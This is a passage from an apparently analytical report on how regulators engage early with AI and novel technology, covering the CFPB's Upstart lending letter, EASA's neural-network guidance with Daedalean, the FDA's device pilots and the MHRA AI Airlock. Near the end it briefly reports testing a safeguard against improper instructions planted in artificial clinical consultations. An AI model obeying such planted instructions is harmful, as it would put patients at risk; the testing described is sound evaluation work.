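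One drawback is that firms that spend six months building on one supplier's model have a reason to stay with it. With 21 participants, the effect on the market is tiny, but a regulator that wants to avoid lock-in could offer models from several competing suppliers.

The FCA also has limited power over companies that supply AI models. A supplier that only provides a model generally needs no FCA authorisation, although this depends on what it does for the firm. A 2023 law lets the Treasury designate a supplier as critical to the financial system, which gives regulators direct powers over it, mainly to keep services running. In most cases the FCA has to work through the bank or start-up that bought the model, by asking what it tested, how its contract covers updates, and whether it can switch the system off.

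The FCA therefore sees many AI products early in their development, but only after the models inside them have been built. British inspectors similarly reviewed the EPR reactor before any British plant existed but after its design was finished. Some respondents asked the FCA to use AI Live Testing to work out what a firm must do when a supplier will not explain its model. The evaluation due in early 2027 will be the FCA's first chance to publish an answer based on completed tests.

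## Upstart: a US regulator reviews a machine-learning lending model

Many products in the FCA's AI schemes run on models from other companies. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces American law on consumer loans and similar products, had a more direct view of one lending model because Upstart, the California online lending platform that built it, agreed to report on it. In September 2017 the CFPB gave Upstart the agency's first no-action letter, and the arrangement lasted until June 2022.

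### The model and the law

Upstart launched its platform in 2014. People apply for a loan online, Upstart's model assesses them, and a partner bank lends the money. The model uses machine learning to work out from past loans which facts about borrowers predict repayment. It estimates how likely an applicant is to default or repay early, and uses that estimate to set an interest rate. If that rate is above the lender's limit, the applicant gets no loan.

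Upstart's model used credit scores and income, along with work history and education, including the college an applicant attended. In its *Request for a No-Action Letter* (2017), Upstart argued that credit scores undervalue people with short credit histories, such as young people and recent immigrants.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the CFPB's Regulation B forbid lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion, national origin and age. A lender can break this law through disparate treatment, which includes using race, or a close stand-in for it, as a model input. A lender can also break it through disparate impact, when a neutral-looking practice disproportionately harms a protected group and either serves no legitimate business need or serves one that a less discriminatory alternative would also meet.

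An applicant's college is a sensitive variable because American colleges differ greatly in racial make-up. In 2012 the CFPB warned that lenders who judged students by their college's loan default rate might put minority borrowers at a disadvantage.

### What the CFPB promised in 2017

Upstart told the CFPB that legal uncertainty had made it hard to raise capital and had made the company wary of expanding. It thought the general principles of the law were clear enough, but it was unsure how they would apply as the model evolved and the mix of applicants changed.

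In the letter, dated 14 September 2017, CFPB staff said they had "no present intention" to recommend enforcement or supervisory action under the Act over the model as Upstart had described it (CFPB, 2017). The letter applied for three years. It did not bind the CFPB, and staff could withdraw it at any time, for instance if Upstart changed the product's material features. Staff took no position on whether the model was lawful.

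In return, Upstart agreed to test whether the model treated protected groups worse and whether it widened access to credit. It would send the CFPB the results, provide the underlying data on request, and give notice before making new variables eligible for use. According to the CFPB's announcement, Upstart would also report on the applications it received and how it decided them.

The CFPB reviewed Upstart's model while machine-learning lending was still new, but after the platform had already produced more than 80,000 loans worth over $1 billion. The CFPB's *Policy on No-Action Letters* (2019) records that the agency designed the original scheme to produce at most three letters a year and issued only one in total.

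### The 2019 results

In August 2019 the CFPB published some of Upstart's results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter*. Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than a traditional model, and its average annual percentage rate (APR), the yearly cost of a loan including fees, was 16 percent lower. Approvals were 23 to 29 percent higher in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested, 32 percent higher for applicants under 25, and about twice as high for people with middling credit scores of 620 to 660.

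The 16 percent is a relative reduction in the rate, not a drop in percentage points. In its application to renew the letter, Upstart (2020) put the 2018 reduction at 3.57 points. Together, these figures imply an average APR of about 22 percent under the traditional model and just under 19 percent under Upstart's.

Upstart ran the comparison itself, and the CFPB did not replicate it. The traditional model was a hypothetical one that Upstart built from ordinary credit and application data, without machine learning, so the size of the gain depends on how well that model represents what banks do. The results also combine the effects of the new data and the new technique, so they do not show whether data on applicants' colleges contributed to the gain.

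The comparison is also a poor measure of gaps between groups. Suppose a traditional model approves 40 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants. If a new model raises both figures by 27 percent, it approves about 51 and 38. Both groups gain, but the Black approval rate is still 75 percent of the white one. The CFPB reported that tests for discrimination found no disparities requiring further analysis, but those tests also used the traditional model as the baseline.

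The CFPB stated that its post was not an endorsement, but Upstart introduced the loan approval figure on its website with the words "According to the CFPB". Critics of the British sandbox similarly worry that people may mistake a regulator's involvement for its approval.

### The college test

In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an American campaign group, published a test of Upstart's website. KPBS (2020) reported that the center's staff applied for dozens of loans as the same fictional man, a 24-year-old financial analyst in New York earning $50,000 a year, and changed only his college. He would pay $3,499 more in interest and fees on a five-year, $30,000 loan as a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, than as a graduate of New York University.

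Five Democratic senators then questioned Upstart and other lenders. *Use of Educational Data to Make Credit Determinations*, from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, explains that Upstart sorted colleges into eight groups by their students' average admission test scores. Applicants' prices therefore depended partly on their classmates' test scores. In their review, the senators urged the CFPB to end the letter and said that Upstart should have compared Black and Hispanic applicants with similar white applicants instead of with a hypothetical model.

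Upstart disputed the campaign group's conclusions. A test with one fictional borrower can show that the college affected his price, but not how the model treated Black applicants on average. The test also doesn't contradict the 2019 results, since a Howard graduate could pay more than a New York University graduate and still pay less than a traditional lender would charge.

In response to the criticism, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by test scores and began grouping them by graduates' average income. For colleges where one racial group made up at least 80 percent of students, it adjusted the figures so that these colleges matched the others on average. For example, if graduates of these colleges earned $40,000 on average and graduates of other colleges earned $50,000, one of these colleges whose graduates earned $44,000 would count the same as another college whose graduates earned $55,000,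 since both are 10 percent above their own group's average.

The CFPB had known since 2017 that the model used applicants' colleges, and had been receiving quarterly reports, but a campaign group posing as a customer brought about this public change.

### What the independent monitor found

On 1 December 2020 Upstart, the Student Borrower Protection Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as monitor to examine the model. The monitor had much fuller access to the model and data than the campaigners had. Its final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), summarises more than three years of work.

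The monitor found no sign that any individual variable was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age, though its method could not rule out that combinations of variables were. Price differences between groups were too small to need further review, but the model approved Black applicants at significantly lower rates. Such gaps are common in credit models and do not prove a violation, but a lender with such a gap must look for a fairer alternative. Upstart called the gap an industry-wide problem that reflects decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores.

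These findings apply to the model after Upstart changed its treatment of colleges. Nobody with full access published a test of the version the campaign group had criticised.

The monitor then found an alternative model that would probably have met Upstart's needs while narrowing the gap for Black applicants. Upstart updated its model before the monitor could finish the analysis, so the monitor could not recommend the alternative. It instead asked Upstart to run the same search for every future version. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, including stronger tests before each update.

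Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how accurate an alternative model must be. Suppose the current model scores 80 on accuracy, with a margin of error of 2 either way, and a fairer model scores 79.2. The monitor would accept the fairer model because its score is within that margin. Upstart compared the two models on the same loans, and would reject the fairer one if it was reliably worse, say by 0.8 with a margin of error of 0.3.

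Upstart's method is better at detecting small differences in accuracy, and the company argued that its lenders and investors are very sensitive to accuracy. The monitor replied that a difference can be real and still too small to matter in business. Developers tune a model to be as accurate as possible, so almost any fairer alternative will be slightly less accurate, and a rule that requires equal accuracy would seldom allow a change. The monitor accepted that a court might side with Upstart.

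### Why the letter ended in 2022

The CFPB had renewed the letter on 30 November 2020, the day before the monitoring agreement, on terms that gave both sides more than the earlier letter had. It promised that for 36 months it "will not" take action over discrimination arising from the described model, and Upstart could rely on this promise (CFPB 2020). Upstart had to give notice of significant changes before making them. It also had to supply technical reports and regular test results, research less discriminatory models, and give the CFPB access to the software code it used to carry out the plan.

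On 13 April 2022 Upstart told the CFPB that it intended to add a significant number of new variables. The CFPB asked for more time to review them. On 27 May Upstart asked to shorten the letter's term so that it would expire three days later. On 8 June the CFPB treated this as a request to end the letter and ended it.

The order confirms that Upstart wanted to change the model faster than the agency could review it. According to RegReport's *Bureau terminates lending firm's 'no action letter' over fair lending laws* (2022), Upstart wanted to respond to "the rapid pace of change in credit markets" and expected to make more urgent revisions. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022) reports that the CFPB agreed its review "would prevent them from making quick business decisions". Upstart had a fair reason for haste, because a lender with an outdated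 risk model may misprice its loans.

In May 2022 the CFPB replaced the office that issued the letters and called the programme ineffective. American Banker's *CFPB ends no-action letter with fintech lender Upstart Network* reports that Upstart also gave this change as a reason for leaving. Because the agency was moving away from such letters, Upstart had less to gain by waiting for a review.

The CFPB also admitted in the order that, after almost five years of reports, it had "not performed the analysis necessary to conclude" whether the model broke the law. It feared that the public would mistake the letter for an endorsement, and said that keeping the letter responsibly would require closer monitoring, and so more time and resources.

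The missing analysis makes it hard to apply Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, because what the public interest required depends on whether the model was lawful. The letter was clearly valuable to Upstart, but the CFPB asked for more reporting when it renewed the letter, and it refused to hurry its last review.

### Approving one version of a changing model

Both letters covered the model that Upstart had described in its applications. By 2020 Upstart had released nine major versions in six years, or about one every eight months, along with many minor ones. At that pace, it would release four or five major versions during the term of a 36-month letter.

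Upstart estimated that its model's advantage in accuracy over a traditional one had grown by an average of 1.34 percent a month, so waiting six months for a review of each version would forgo a gain of about 8 percent. Skipping the review also carries a risk, because a new variable can introduce discrimination that was absent from the version the regulator saw. The published terms of the 2020 letter set no deadline for the CFPB's reviews and do not define a "significant" change, though the full plan is confidential.

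A regulator can avoid reviewing every version of a model by approving the limits of future changes in advance, as the FDA does with change control plans for AI medical devices. When Upstart's model changed before the monitor had finished its review, the monitor took a related approach and recommended a testing procedure for Upstart to repeat at each update. This approach requires the regulator and the company to agree first on what counts as passing, and the monitor and Upstart could not agree on that.

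In January 2025 the CFPB adopted a stricter rule on product changes. Under its *Policy Statement on No-Action Letters* (2025), a letter would lapse automatically once the product no longer matched the description in it, unless the firm obtained an amended letter. The CFPB wanted to stop firms from negotiating a letter and then changing the product. A firm like Upstart might have had to apply for an amendment with each major version of its model, or write a description so broad that it revealed little.

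### The CFPB's policy in 2026

Companies had little time to use the 2025 policy. The CFPB's earlier policies on no-action letters and sandboxes had expired on 30 September 2022, after the agency concluded that they neither encouraged helpful innovation nor met its standards for transparency, as ICBA's *CFPB ending no-action letter, sandbox policies* (2022) reported. The agency began taking applications again on 8 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. That May, under the Trump administration, it withdrew the new policy along with many other guidance documents, according to Venable's *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025). It does not appear to have replaced the policy since.

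Lenders may also have less reason to ask for a letter. In November 2025 the CFPB proposed removing disparate impact from Regulation B, and in June 2026 Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines* referred to a recent rollback of the agency's fair-lending rule. Upstart's 2020 application centred on uncertainty about how to show that an AI model has no unjustified disparate impact. If federal regulators stop asking about disparate impact, lenders will no longer need their reassurance, and the regulators will have one less reason to examine the models.

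## Neural networks in aircraft: the European regulator's joint projects

The CFPB struggled to review a lending model that Upstart kept changing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which approves aircraft designs for the European Union, has so far avoided that difficulty by accepting only neural networks that stop learning before approval. It chose this limit and several others during joint research projects with Daedalean, a Zurich start-up founded in 2016 that wants to build a fully autonomous autopilot.

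### Why line-by-line approval does not fit a neural network

A fault that could destroy an airliner should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can show this by flying, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Aviation authorities therefore examine how developers wrote the software as well as how it performs.

Under the usual standard for aircraft software (DO-178C in the United States, ED-12C in Europe), developers break down what a system must do into increasingly detailed requirements, then write code for each one. In the more critical software, every piece of code must trace back to a requirement, because code that serves no requirement might do something nobody intended. Developers also record which lines their tests have run and investigate any that the tests missed. Engineers draw the process as a V, with requirements leading down to code on the left and tests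 leading back up on the right.

A neural network has very little code to trace. A few loops multiply the input by stored numbers, called weights, and add up the results. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's answers match a collection of examples. No engineer can say which requirement a particular weight serves. Developers use networks for tasks such as recognising a runway because programmers can't write down the steps. The check on untested lines also loses its value, because a single photograph can run every line of the program. According to the press release in Airscope's *EASA and Daedalean Created Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks* (2020), existing rules offered developers no way to show that a learned system complied.

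### Landing guidance, traffic detection and the W-shaped process

EASA calls its joint projects Innovation Partnership Contracts. A partner company gets advice from the agency's engineers, who see its technology before anyone applies to have it approved. The first project with Daedalean ran from July 2019 to March 2020 and studied a camera system that finds the runway and guides the pilot down to it.

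The second project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and studied a system for spotting other aircraft. Airliners already carry collision-avoidance equipment, but it depends on devices in the other aircraft, which many gliders and drones lack. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes Daedalean's system, which cuts a 12-megapixel image into tiles of 512 by 512 pixels and uses a neural network to draw a box around anything that might be an aircraft. Ordinary software then links the boxes from successive images into tracks and drops brief false alarms. The team could have used a second network for the linking, but chose ordinary software to make the safety analysis easier.

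The main product of the first project was a new development process that turns the V into a W. The developer starts with requirements, as before, then collects and labels data to match them. Next, the developer makes choices such as which kinds of network to try and how to measure success, then trains the network and tests it on data not used in training. This test is the middle peak of the W and has no equivalent in conventional software.

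In the second half of the process, the developer moves the network onto the aircraft's computer. Engineers often shrink the network first, for instance by rounding its weights, and it then runs on different hardware. Either change could alter its answers, so the developer has to check that it still performs as well as it did in the laboratory. The last step is an independent check that the developer used the data properly and that the data match the requirements.

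### Data coverage and unseen images

The W-shaped process replaces the check that every line of code serves a requirement with checks on whether the data cover the conditions in which the system will fly and how well the network will perform on images outside its training data.

The first depends on stating the conditions exactly. For traffic detection, they included daylight from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, clear weather, a height of at least 300 feet above the ground, and bank angles of up to 60 degrees. Five conditions divided into ten ranges each give 100,000 combinations, and a million images gathered on convenient flights would include no examples of many of them. Average accuracy can therefore look excellent even if the data include no images from a steep turn with a low sun ahead.

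The second question has a mathematical answer under certain conditions. If a network is tested on n independent images, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true error rate exceeds the measured one by no more than √(ln(1/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 images and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 1.2 percentage points. Cutting the margin to 0.1 points takes about 1.5 million images.

However, video frames are not independent. If the sun dazzles the camera in one frame, it probably does in the next. If each error lasts about 60 frames, or two seconds, ten thousand frames are equivalent to roughly 167 independent images, and the margin grows to more than nine points. British inspectors made a similar objection to the EPR's safety figures.

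The developer must also keep the test images out of training. Cima and colleagues warn that trying several networks on the same test set can invalidate the guarantee, much as choosing a drug trial's main outcome after seeing the results can invalidate its findings. The formula also holds only while the camera sees scenes like those in the test images. Daedalean's designs therefore include a monitor that looks for unfamiliar images, though it can miss some.

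### The American study

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ran its own project with Daedalean from September 2020 to September 2021. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) applied the W-shaped process to the landing system in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. The FAA wanted to consider the system for small private aircraft as a low-risk first use. About 41 percent of accidents to small non-commercial aeroplanes happen during landing. The system might also help pilots when satellite navigation fails.

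On 31 March 2021, with FAA researchers present, the team flew two flights and eighteen approaches in Florida. They concluded that the system performed well and that they understood its failures. Eighteen approaches can expose practical problems but provide almost no evidence about rare ones. Balduzzi and colleagues also mapped the W-shaped process onto the objectives of DO-178C, so that officials could see which parts of the old standard still applied.

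Daedalean employees wrote the whole report, which tested the company's own product with a method it had helped to invent. The FAA sponsored the work and planned to use it in making policy, but the report states that it "does not constitute FAA policy".

### What EASA accepted first and what it left for later

EASA turned the projects into guidance in a series of concept papers. The first, on systems that assist a person (Level 1), appeared as a draft in April 2021 and in final form that December. Issue 2, published in March 2024, added systems that share tasks with a person who can overrule them (Level 2).

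In Issue 2, EASA covered only networks that the developer has frozen at the time of approval, and excluded any that keep learning in service. This is the simplest solution to the problem the CFPB failed to solve, because it ensures that the network used in flight is the one the regulator examined.

EASA also tied its acceptance to how much harm a failure could do. Aviation engineers give software an assurance level, from A, the strictest, downwards. The table shows EASA's initial position on supervised learning, which uses examples with the right answers attached, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns in data without such answers.

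| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, such as loss of the aircraft | Not yet | Not yet |
| B | Hazardous, such as serious injury to some of those on board | Not yet | Not yet |
| C | Major, such as a much heavier workload for the crew | Accepted | Not yet |
| D | Minor | Accepted | Accepted |

EASA said the gaps existed because it had little experience of such systems in service, and because nobody had yet worked out how to meet some of its objectives at the highest assurance levels. Developers also could not assign a lower assurance level to a learned component, although designers can sometimes do this for ordinary parts that have a backup. EASA accepted that it might never fully understand how a network works, and asked developers to deal with the remaining risk in other ways.

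That left advanced automation (Level 3) and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. EASA took up both in a proposed Issue 3 in June 2026. The agency therefore accepted the designs it could assess and postponed the rest, without having to decide which type was best.

### From concept paper to proposed rules

EASA presented its first concept paper as guidance, but soon relied on it in a "special condition", a requirement the agency can impose on a product when existing rules don't fit a new feature. The special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems*, applies to small aeroplanes. EASA did not consult the public on it separately, saying it had already consulted on the technical content.

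EASA also based its plan for general AI rules on Issue 2. It published the first proposal on 10 November 2025, opening a three-month consultation. The proposal adapts the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems to aviation. According to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, the proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning. A second proposal, due in 2026, would add the requirements to the rules for particular fields such as aircraft design and air traffic control.

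*Navigating the Runway* (Halldale) reports that in response the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, objected to "black box" systems. In September 2026 the rules were still a proposal. A paper EASA wrote for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities (EASA, 2026) did not list the second proposal among the agency's recent work, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described the agency as still moving towards requirements for each field. EASA's paper advised other authorities to hold early, non-binding technical talks with developers to avoid late surprises.

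### The first approval went to another company

Daedalean's first product is PilotEye, a version of the traffic detector that it developed with the American avionics maker Avidyne. Avidyne applied to the FAA for approval in December 2021, and EASA reviewed the product at the same time, according to Future Transport News' *Behind the Scenes*. In early 2024 Daedalean hoped for approval by the end of that year or soon after, AIN (2024) reported. By October 2025 no regulator had approved any safety-critical AI for civil aircraft, according to AOPA, the American private pilots' association. EASA's AI programme manager, Guillaume Soudain, then said a traffic detector might be approved early in 2026 (CAPA, *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*). PilotEye does not appear to have been approved since.

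Regulators have already approved a simpler system, an alert from the Brazilian manufacturer Embraer that uses neural networks to warn pilots when they may run off the end of the runway. In December 2025 ANAC, Brazil's aviation regulator, issued a special condition for the alert, noting that its networks are frozen and that it only warns the crew. Brazil approved it in 2026, and EASA followed in July for Embraer's E2 family of jets, as reported in Le Journal de l'Aviation's *Le système ROAAS d’Embraer certifié pour la famille E-Jet E2 en Europe* (2026).

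Embraer's alert uses a few quantities, including speed, weight, flap position, braking capacity and runway condition. One tile of Daedalean's camera image contains 786,432 numbers. Engineers can check a few quantities across their whole range, but they can only sample the images a camera might see. This difference probably explains the order of approval better than how long each company had been talking to the regulator.

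### Did early contact shape the designs or the rules?

EASA carried the W-shaped process from the first joint report into its concept papers and used the landing system as one of its worked examples. Cima and colleagues say discussions with Daedalean enriched the guidance, which EASA was drafting at the same time.

There is much less evidence that EASA changed Daedalean's designs. Nothing published resembles the inspectors' letter about the EPR, which named a fault and led to new equipment. EASA's limits do seem to have affected what the company could sell first. AIN (2025) reports that PilotEye and its helicopter version both aim for level C, the highest that EASA would accept for a learned component, and both leave the flying to the pilot. But Daedalean may have planned to start with such products anyway. EASA took its three levels of AI from the industry's forecasts, which predicted that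 assistance would come first and autonomy last.

The early work may also have saved time, though nobody can measure how much. Without it, the agency would have had to develop its method while an application was waiting. But PilotEye's application dates from December 2021, so a regulator can agree on a method early and still take years to apply it.

### Helping to write the test

Daedalean helped write the method by which regulators would judge its products. Six EASA officials and seven Daedalean employees wrote the second report, and Soudain, one of the six, later wrote Issue 2 of the guidance. Daedalean holds the report's copyright. A technical appendix on graphics chips stayed confidential until the company released it in January 2024, according to EASA and Daedalean's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024). When the report came out, Daedalean's chief executive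 told Aviation Today (2021) that the report and EASA's guidance would help set the baseline for certifying the company's product.

A method built around one firm's camera system may suit that firm better than its rivals. Developers of reinforcement learning, for instance, had to wait until June 2026 for even draft guidance. EASA had a safety reason for this delay, which could otherwise count as weak capture. The limits also worked against Daedalean, which aims for full autonomy. A disclaimer in the joint report rules out any promise of future approval.

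Others have also checked the method. A group that included Airbus and Thales published compatible findings in 2021. EASA later managed a two-year project on how developers could demonstrate compliance, and gave the work to Airbus's safety consultancy, a French state laboratory and a software firm. These reviewers make EASA less dependent on Daedalean, though most of them also come from the industry or sell to it. On this record, the central condition for capture is not met, because nobody has shown that policy moved away from the public interest.

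### How the Boeing 737 MAX differs

The Boeing 737 MAX is a stronger case of a company judging itself. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight-control function called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee published its findings in September 2020.

The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of an airliner, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to review the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The company still pays them. In 2012, according to the committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed a response within four seconds. Several of the authorised employees knew of the result but did not tell the FAA.

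Boeing also had a reason to make MCAS look minor. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX. In 2013 its staff agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing function, because a new function might require more certification work and training. In a 2016 company survey, 39 percent of the authorised employees who replied reported perceiving undue pressure. The committee also found that, on other safety issues, FAA managers had overruled their own engineers at Boeing's urging, and it condemned the agency's "grossly insufficient oversight".

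Boeing employees decided whether a particular aircraft, the 737 MAX, met the rules, and deliveries and a sales promise depended on their answer. Daedalean helped draft a general method, most of which EASA published, and regulators still decided whether to approve each product. Critics could read the published parts and criticize them before any aircraft relied on the method, whereas the FAA's own specialists did not have the facts about MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software. Congress tightened the American system in December 2020, and the FAA must now approve each company employee who acts on its behalf.

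The two cases could still become more alike. AIN reported in 2024 that Daedalean had applied to become an EASA-approved design organisation. Such companies can classify changes to their own designs as major or minor and approve the minor ones themselves. Engineers can point to the lines that changed in ordinary software, but retraining a network can change its answer to any image without changing any code. EASA will therefore have to say when, if ever, a company may classify retraining as a minor change.

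## AI medical devices: the FDA pilot, change plans and the UK Airlock

The first company to bring a regulator a new kind of product usually waits longer than those that follow. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017), the economist Ariel Stern compared how long the FDA took to approve the first high-risk medical device of each type and later devices of the same type. The first device spent 7.2 months longer under review, or 34 percent, which implies about 28 months for the first device and 21 for later ones. Stern estimated that such a delay costs at least 7 percent of the total cost of bringing a high-risk device to market.

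Earlier research had found that being first was an advantage in drug review. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* reports Stern's explanation that drugs are fairly similar to one another and the FDA has judged them for decades, whereas devices vary much more. Among devices, the wait had little to do with how novel the technology was, but it fell after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to arise because nobody has settled what evidence should count. A regulator can work on that before any application arrives, as EASA did with Daedalean. The study cannot fully separate the effects of the regulator's inexperience from those of the applicant's, since the first applicant has no earlier application to copy.

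### Judging the developer instead of the product

Software adds to the difficulty because a company may want to update it every few weeks. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, reviews most of those above the lowest class before sale, and may review them again after a significant change.

In July 2017 the FDA began a pilot that would assess the developer as well as the device. It chose nine firms, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche. It stopped at nine because the Paperwork Reduction Act requires an agency to get clearance from the White House budget office before asking ten or more parties the same questions.

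Under the plan, the FDA would first assess how a firm builds and maintains software, including how it tests releases, tracks defects, answers complaints and fixes security holes. Once a firm had passed, the agency would use a product's risk to decide whether to review it, and any review would be shorter than usual. The firm would then send the FDA data on how the product performed in use.

The FDA described its tests of this idea in *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022). Staff first went back to old applications and replaced some of the software documents with the results of an appraisal of the firm. They could work with either a bare statement that the firm had passed or a detailed report, but medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. The agency then planned to run mock reviews alongside the ordinary ones, which still decided whether each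 product went on sale.

The FDA could legally run the live tests only through De Novo classification, its route for new types of device with low or moderate risk. A De Novo decision sets conditions for the whole type, so conditions written for a firm that the FDA had appraised would also have applied to equivalent devices from firms it had not appraised. The agency could not require the nine firms to provide anything beyond what the law already required, and few of their products suited the De Novo route. In September 2022 it concluded that it needed new powers from Congress. At least one expert had warned it of this early on, according to RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report*.

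New powers would not have solved all the pilot's problems. The FDA had not fixed its criteria before the first appraisals, so the results were too vague to support decisions. It collected 250 possible measures of a firm's performance and sorted them into nine groups, such as defects, complaints and security. It also found that appraising a firm could not replace checking each device's clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices, and that these checks were especially valuable for novel ones. A firm's good record shows that it avoids familiar mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about a design whose ways of failing nobody has yet seen.

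### Approving changes in advance

Three months after the pilot ended, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. The December 2022 law that tightened accelerated approval for drugs also added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. This section lets the FDA approve a device together with a change control plan, which describes future changes to the device. The device must be acceptable without any of those changes, so a company cannot win approval for a weak product by promising to improve it. The FDA can also require the maker to meet performance standards for each change and to notify people if the changed device does not work as intended.

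The FDA had already accepted such a plan in February 2020 for Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The statute put the practice on a firmer footing, and the agency issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

- a description of the intended changes, specific enough for the FDA to review each one;
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests a new version must pass, and how the company will release it and tell users;
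- an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's examples is software that reads heart, blood pressure and oxygen signals in intensive care and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided the software still catches as many real emergencies. If a retrained version passes the agreed tests, the maker can release it. If the maker then finds that the software can predict instability 15 minutes ahead and wants to advertise this, it must apply again because the plan does not cover that change. Staff would use a forecast differently from an alarm that calls for immediate action, and nobody has tested whether they would use it safely.

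The pass mark matters as much as the list of changes. If the alarm catches 95 of every 100 emergencies and the plan forbids any fall in that figure, a new version that catches only 92 would fail, even if it halved the false alarms and tired nurses preferred it. Upstart and its monitor never agreed on such a trade-off, but a change control plan requires the manufacturer and the regulator to settle it before the first update.

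### The AI Airlock and its pilot

In Britain the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices, but private organisations called approved bodies assess individual products. Makers of most devices in the lowest class, Class I, certify their own. In spring 2024 the MHRA opened the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox meant to find out where the rules fit AI devices badly. Unlike the FCA's sandbox, it does not give customers access to products under a special licence. The agency stresses in *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025) that the scheme "is not a route to market".

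The MHRA chose five of the forty developers that applied to the pilot, and four finished, according to its *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025). One was AutoMedica, whose SmartGuideline looks up passages in official British treatment guidelines before answering medical questions. It invented nothing in its answers to 436 questions, while a model without the look-up step invented information 23 times, or in about 5 percent of answers. As with the output tests the FCA is considering, a perfect score does not rule out rare errors, here in up to about 0.7 percent of answers.

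Newton's Tree tested software that monitors other AI products. It reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found that staff at one of them relied too heavily on the AI, partly because they were tired and short of time. OncoFlow studied how to explain an AI system's advice to different audiences. Philips used a language model to generate 4,000 artificial radiology reports, and a language model helped grade them. The MHRA warned that this was circular, because the grader may share the errors of the model it grades.

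### Seven products in phase 2

Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants. The table follows the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

| Product | What it does | Question for the Airlock | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORTUS | Writes notes from consultations | When does it go beyond note-taking? | Artificial and real consultations, workshop |
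| Nu and Aegis (Numan) | Chat and monitoring for weight loss | When does wellness support become a medical device? | Workshop |
| Safe Summarisation (NHS England) | Summarises hospital stays | Can a change control plan govern a language model? | Artificial notes, workshop |
| Eye2Gene | Predicts the gene behind an eye disease | How can anyone monitor performance in rare diseases? | Workshop |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by cancer risk | Does it work across skin tones? | Workshop |
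| PANProfiler Colorectal | Reads bowel cancer slides | Which measures of accuracy apply? | Slide data, workshop |
| Octopath | Reads cancer slides | How should a maker validate and update it? | Workshop |

Four of the seven products therefore went through expert discussion only. Even the "real-world" tests used past or artificial data and had no effect on patients' care. The developers ran the tests and analysed the results themselves, with the MHRA advising on the design.

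Some products raised questions that had not come up under older rules. In Octopath's workshop, the developers described software that found 32 percent more dividing cells than pathologists did, and chemical staining suggested that many of the extra ones were real. If so, agreement with pathologists is the wrong test, because it would penalize the software for correct findings. Genetic tests are inconclusive in more than 40 percent of the cases Eye2Gene's developers deal with, so nobody can say whether Eye2Gene's predictions in those cases were correct.

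### When a note-taker strays beyond its purpose

The strongest evidence on language models comes from TORTUS, which doctors already use to generate notes of consultations. Its maker registered it as a Class I device for paperwork, but software that influences a diagnosis may belong in a higher class. The *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026) includes the maker's own account of a test that compared every passage of a generated note with the transcript of the consultation. When the transcript did not support a passage, a second language model judged whether the passage could affect a diagnosis, a prescription or another clinical decision. If any unsupported passage could, the whole note was classed as out of scope.

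With no safeguards, 39 percent of notes from real consultations fell into that group. A program called the Shell, which removes invented content, cut the share to 17 percent. Adding a second safeguard, which blocks improper instructions typed by users, did not help, and the share with both was 20 percent. The second safeguard had worked well on artificial consultations because the testers had planted such instructions in every one, but real doctors rarely type them.

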